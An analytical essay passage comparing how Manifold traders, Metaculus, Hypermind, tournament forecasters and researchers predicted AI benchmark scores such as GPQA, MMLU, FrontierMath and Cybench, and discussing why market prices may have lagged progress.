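The rules require 95% on the "standard 448-question GPQA", which is the Main set, but developers seldom report scores on that set. If a Diamond score were enough, the answer would be 2026. The creator may not have noticed the difference between the two sets. The 88.4% given as the record is close to the 87.5% that Elon Musk's company xAI reported on Diamond for its Grok 4 model, released the same month. The rules also accept a public leaderboard entry as proof, and leaderboards mostly list Diamond scores.

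Main may be harder to pass at 95% than Diamond, because that score allows only 22 misses. A model that scored 96.3% on Diamond would miss about seven of its questions, leaving 15 misses for the other 250 in Main, so it would need 94% on those. They include questions that Diamond excludes because an expert's answer differed from the writer's. Errors in the answer key could also make 95% unreachable, as with 99% on MMLU.

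The March copies show no settlement, and no later copy survives. If nobody verifies a qualifying score by 1 January 2030, the market resolves "Not Applicable" and traders normally get their mana back. The 67% was therefore the traders' estimate of the chance that a qualifying score would come in 2026, if one came at all. Traders had reason to bet against 2026 if they expected a researcher to run the Main set in 2027, but not if they merely doubted that anyone would ever run it.

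## Did traders underestimate progress, and did other forecasters do better?

Manifold's traders seem to have been too cautious about whether a model would beat GPQA's experts and too confident about a new Llama model, but there are too few markets to tell whether they were consistently biased in either direction. Other groups forecast the same scores and often recorded more clearly what they expected and when, so their results help distinguish the traders' errors from the difficulty of forecasting these scores.

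### How well did other forecasters predict MMLU?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on MMLU and three other benchmarks from Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score any model would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. For 2022 they expected 57.1% on MMLU. The actual best score was 67.5%, far out in the tail of their distribution.

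They did worse on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where they expected 12.7% and the best model got 50.3%. That miss was partly luck, because Google released the model responsible, Minerva, on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast would probably have looked too high if Google had waited a day.

By July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for the top MMLU score in June 2023 was 72.5%, which Steinhardt publicly said seemed too low. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%. On the 19 of MMLU's 57 subjects that cover science and mathematics, however, Google's Minerva scored 75% to Chinchilla's 54.9%. A model with both strengths would score 67.5 + (19/57) × (75 − 54.9), or 74.2%. Hypermind's forecasters therefore expected a lower score after a year of progress than developers could have reached by combining the strengths of two existing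 models.

Steinhardt then estimated how much a new model might raise the record. If progress continued at three-quarters of its recent pace, the record would rise another 10.8 points, to 85%. Adding up the improvements he already knew about gave only 79%. He settled on about 83%, then lowered it slightly to account for the chance that nobody would release a better model.

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that GPT-4's 86.4% was at the 66th percentile of his forecast, so he had given about a one-in-three chance to a score at least that high. The Metaculus crowd's forecast on the same date was slightly higher and therefore slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had until mid-August, a month longer, and could have read his reasoning, but the result was again far outside their distribution.

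| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Target date | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | August 2021 | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind | July 2022 | June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Steinhardt | July 2022 | June 2023 | about 83% | 86.4% |
| Metaculus | July 2022 | June 2024 | 88% | 90.0% |
| Metaculus | July 2022 | June 2025 | 93% | 92.3% |
| Metaculus | August 2023 | June 2024 | 90.2% | 90.0% |

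The Metaculus forecasts were very accurate, especially the one made three years ahead. The 2024 result depends on accepting Google's 32-attempt method for Gemini Ultra. If that score is excluded, the top result is GPT-4o's 88.7%, even closer to the 88% Metaculus expected in 2022. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* had a final median of 86.6% for June 2023, but forecasters probably reached it after OpenAI published GPT-4's score.

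Metaculus's forecasters had an advantage because they could read in the question text of *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* that the 2022 result had landed well outside Hypermind's intervals. Hypermind's forecasters may also have struggled with its software. One of them, commenting on Steinhardt's post, recalled that an earlier version limited how wide a distribution could be, and suspected that displaying the current score pulled uninformed forecasts down towards it.

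The same person had known GPT-4's score months before the public and did not bet on the MMLU question for that reason. Another commenter thought insiders should bet because their bets make the forecast more accurate. If insiders abstain on one site and trade on another, the second site's traders will look like better forecasters even if they are no more skilled.

### Did experts do better than generalists?

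In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI. Some were experts in these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction. Both groups forecast the best MMLU score for June 2024, and both medians were below the 90.2% forecast on Metaculus by August 2023.

Steinhardt used that later Metaculus forecast to check the tournament's 95th percentiles, the scores that each group thought the result had only a 5% chance of exceeding. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, so that percentile equaled Metaculus's median, about 90.2%. It gave a 30% chance of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile, which was therefore somewhat higher.

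Gemini Ultra's MMLU score of 90.0% was barely within the superforecasters' range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* is consistent with this, reporting that superforecasters gave the MMLU outcome a probability of 7.2% and experts gave it 25%. The experts' forecast was respectable, since events with a 25% chance should happen one time in four. But both groups also underestimated progress on MATH and the reading test QuALITY, and they expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad later than it did. Across all four outcomes, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters gave 9.7%.

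General caution about technology doesn't explain these misses, because both groups expected too much from green hydrogen and from machines that capture carbon dioxide. Metaculus forecasters also erred in both directions within AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* covers two series of questions. In the newer one, 69 of the 111 questions had settled, and forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores while overestimating growth in computing power and research output.

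Some forecasters learned from their early mistakes. In 2021, Steinhardt expected lower MATH scores than Hypermind forecast, but the blog Planned Obsolescence cites his 2022 forecasts as a sign that machine-learning researchers were getting better at predicting benchmarks. Manifold's MMLU and GPQA markets opened after most of these lessons were available, so traders in 2024 had less excuse for ignoring a trend than forecasters did in 2021.

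### Did anyone foresee the jump on GPQA?

The closest comparison for GPQA is the Metaculus question by romeodean on the best score before 2025. It opened on 24 March 2024 and attracted 31 forecasters. Their final forecast was 87.6% and the result was 87.7%, but OpenAI had announced o3's score before the question closed, so the forecast mostly reflected that announcement. A fair test would use their forecast from 27 March, when Metaculus took the snapshot it uses for one of its scoring rules, but the question's page displays only the final forecast.

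Claude 3 Opus held the record at the time of that snapshot, with 59.5%, so an accurate forecaster would have had to expect a gain of 28 points in nine months. Probably few did. The forecaster Peter Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence* (2025) that o3's benchmark results were "well beyond what was anticipated at the time".

Metaculus's forecasters may since have become slightly too optimistic. An undated copy of a related Metaculus question shows a forecast of 98.1% for the best GPQA Diamond score of 2026. With less than a month of the year left, the best score is about 97%, a difference of only two questions.

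### Did traders ever expect too much?

Traders were too optimistic about FrontierMath, a set of very hard original problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped to write. In Manifold's *Will an AI score over 80% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025*, 115 traders bet on whether a model would pass 80% by the end of the year. In early 2025 one trader, Bayesian, offered to buy up to Ṁ5,000 of YES at 36%, and another offered to buy Ṁ10,000 of NO at 40%. The price had fallen to 20% by 4 April, and the market's creator, sponge, resolved it NO on 1 January 2026.

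The best score was 40.7%, about half of what YES required. A miss this large suggests that the 35% chance traders gave YES was too high. Anyone who bought NO at that price paid Ṁ0.65 a share and made a 54% profit within the year.

Bayesian argued that a 10% error rate in the benchmark's answers would make 90% much harder to reach than 80%. The traders who put the chance of a 99% score on MMLU at 44% seem to have given less thought to errors in the benchmark.

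A survey on the same benchmark was much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the predictions of 421 people, whom the website AI Digest recruited mostly through its newsletter and social media. As a group they were not sceptical of AI progress, since half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start, including o3 | Median forecast | Result |
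|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a set of human experts. The survey's median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was a score of 40%. Respondents as a group probably wouldn't have put a 35% chance on passing 80%, so the Manifold traders who bought at 35% were likely more optimistic than they were.

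Traders also expected high scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 3,000 difficult questions in more than a hundred subjects. Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* divided the possible scores for the end of 2025 into ten bands. One commenter calculated that the prices implied an expected score of 53.6%, and thought this was quite high. Prices in a copy of the market from 1 August 2025 imply an expected score of about 54%, calculated from the midpoint of each band, and a 79% chance of a score of at least 40%.

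Traders in that market weren't assuming slow progress, but no surviving copy shows how it settled, so it isn't evidence that they were wrong. Some of the probability they put on high scores may have reflected worries about cheating, because the exam's questions were public and several traders discussed whether a developer could train a model to memorise them.

### Why might prices have lagged?

The price in Gabriel Wu's market on GPQA's experts may have been low because the next jump came from a new method. Wildeford credits o1 and o3 with introducing a new approach, while GPT-5, which built on it, landed about where existing trends pointed. Traders couldn't easily have predicted the effect of reasoning training from older models' scores.

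But traders didn't need to foresee reasoning models to expect a YES, because the trend in Claude's GPQA scores already pointed to about 81%. Reasoning models explain why o3 beat that trend by almost 7 points, but not why traders gave only even odds on a threshold the trend was already set to pass. The theory that traders missed a new technique doesn't fit MMLU any better, since Steinhardt attributes GPT-4's gain mainly to scaling up, which had also driven earlier records.

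In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters were less accurate than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The groups' median forecasts were much more accurate than most individuals' forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than the algorithm's. These results cover all 38 settled questions, many about things that change slowly, so the algorithm's advantage may be smaller for AI benchmarks.

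Traders may also have judged how hard a test would be for AI by the status of the people who can pass it. A forum commenter argued this in July 2025, after AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about 30% on the same problems shortly before, which the commenter took to mean that models could already do the task and would soon do it well with more of the same research. In the commenter's view, people who thought 80% was years away were comparing an average contestant with a gold medallist instead of considering how developers improve models. The commenter advised finding hard benchmarks where models already scored above 10% and betting on faster progress than the market expected.

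Wu's market fits this argument. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 7 points short of the threshold, but "human expert" sounds like a much bigger step. FrontierMath is a good counterexample, because o3 had already scored about 24% on problems that can take a professional mathematician days. A trader who followed the commenter's advice and bought YES at 35% would have lost the whole stake.

The commenter's own bet, on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, went badly for a different reason. The market followed a contest that limited each entry to about $50 of computing and barred models that run over the internet, so the leading commercial models didn't count. The commenter sold after reading the rules properly.

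Another forum user replied that the low Olympiad price had mostly reflected doubt about whether anyone would try. The market was at 50% a week before the news and fell to about 26% as no developer announced an attempt. A trader could be optimistic about AI's ability and still price the market at 26%, for example by giving AI a 65% chance of winning gold if a developer entered but only a 40% chance that one would (0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26).

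Traders also give up other opportunities when they lock mana into a slow market. Suppose a trader can earn 30% elsewhere before the market settles, and believes that YES has a 90% chance. Buying YES is worthwhile only if its price is below 69%, because 0.9 divided by the price must be more than 1.3. Buying NO is worthwhile only if the YES price is above 92%. Traders with this view have no reason to trade between those prices, and most of that range is below 90%, so likely events can stay underpriced.

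This might account for a price of 85% on something traders considered nearly certain. The explanation is less convincing for Wu's market at 50%. With the same 30% return available elsewhere, a trader would decline to bet at that price only if they thought the chance of YES was between 35% and 65%. Anyone confident in the trend could have expected to nearly double their mana in five months.

Doubt about whether a qualifying score would appear better explains that market, because a trader there said it affected their estimate. Forecasters had a similar doubt about Cybench, a hacking test. Some of the respondents who explained their forecasts thought developers would avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI considers this one of two main reasons the median forecast was 20 points too low. The other was that respondents assumed the test was hard instead of extending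 the trend.

Doubt about publication explains the MMLU misses less well, because developers routinely reported MMLU scores. But the publication requirement still affected how high those scores went. Steinhardt noted several public techniques that would probably have raised GPT-4's score, but nobody had formally tested them on MMLU. The rules counted only scores in a paper or an official announcement, so a forecaster could be right about a model's capabilities and still guess too high.

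That may have happened with QuALITY. On the Metaculus question *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022), the crowd's final forecast for the start of 2025 was 80.6%, but the question settled at 69.7%. Yet the tournament's organisers count QuALITY among the benchmarks where models did better than forecasters expected. The tournament's forecasts were older and may have been lower, but the Metaculus crowd's final forecast suggests that it knew of models that could score higher than the 69.7% used to settle the question.
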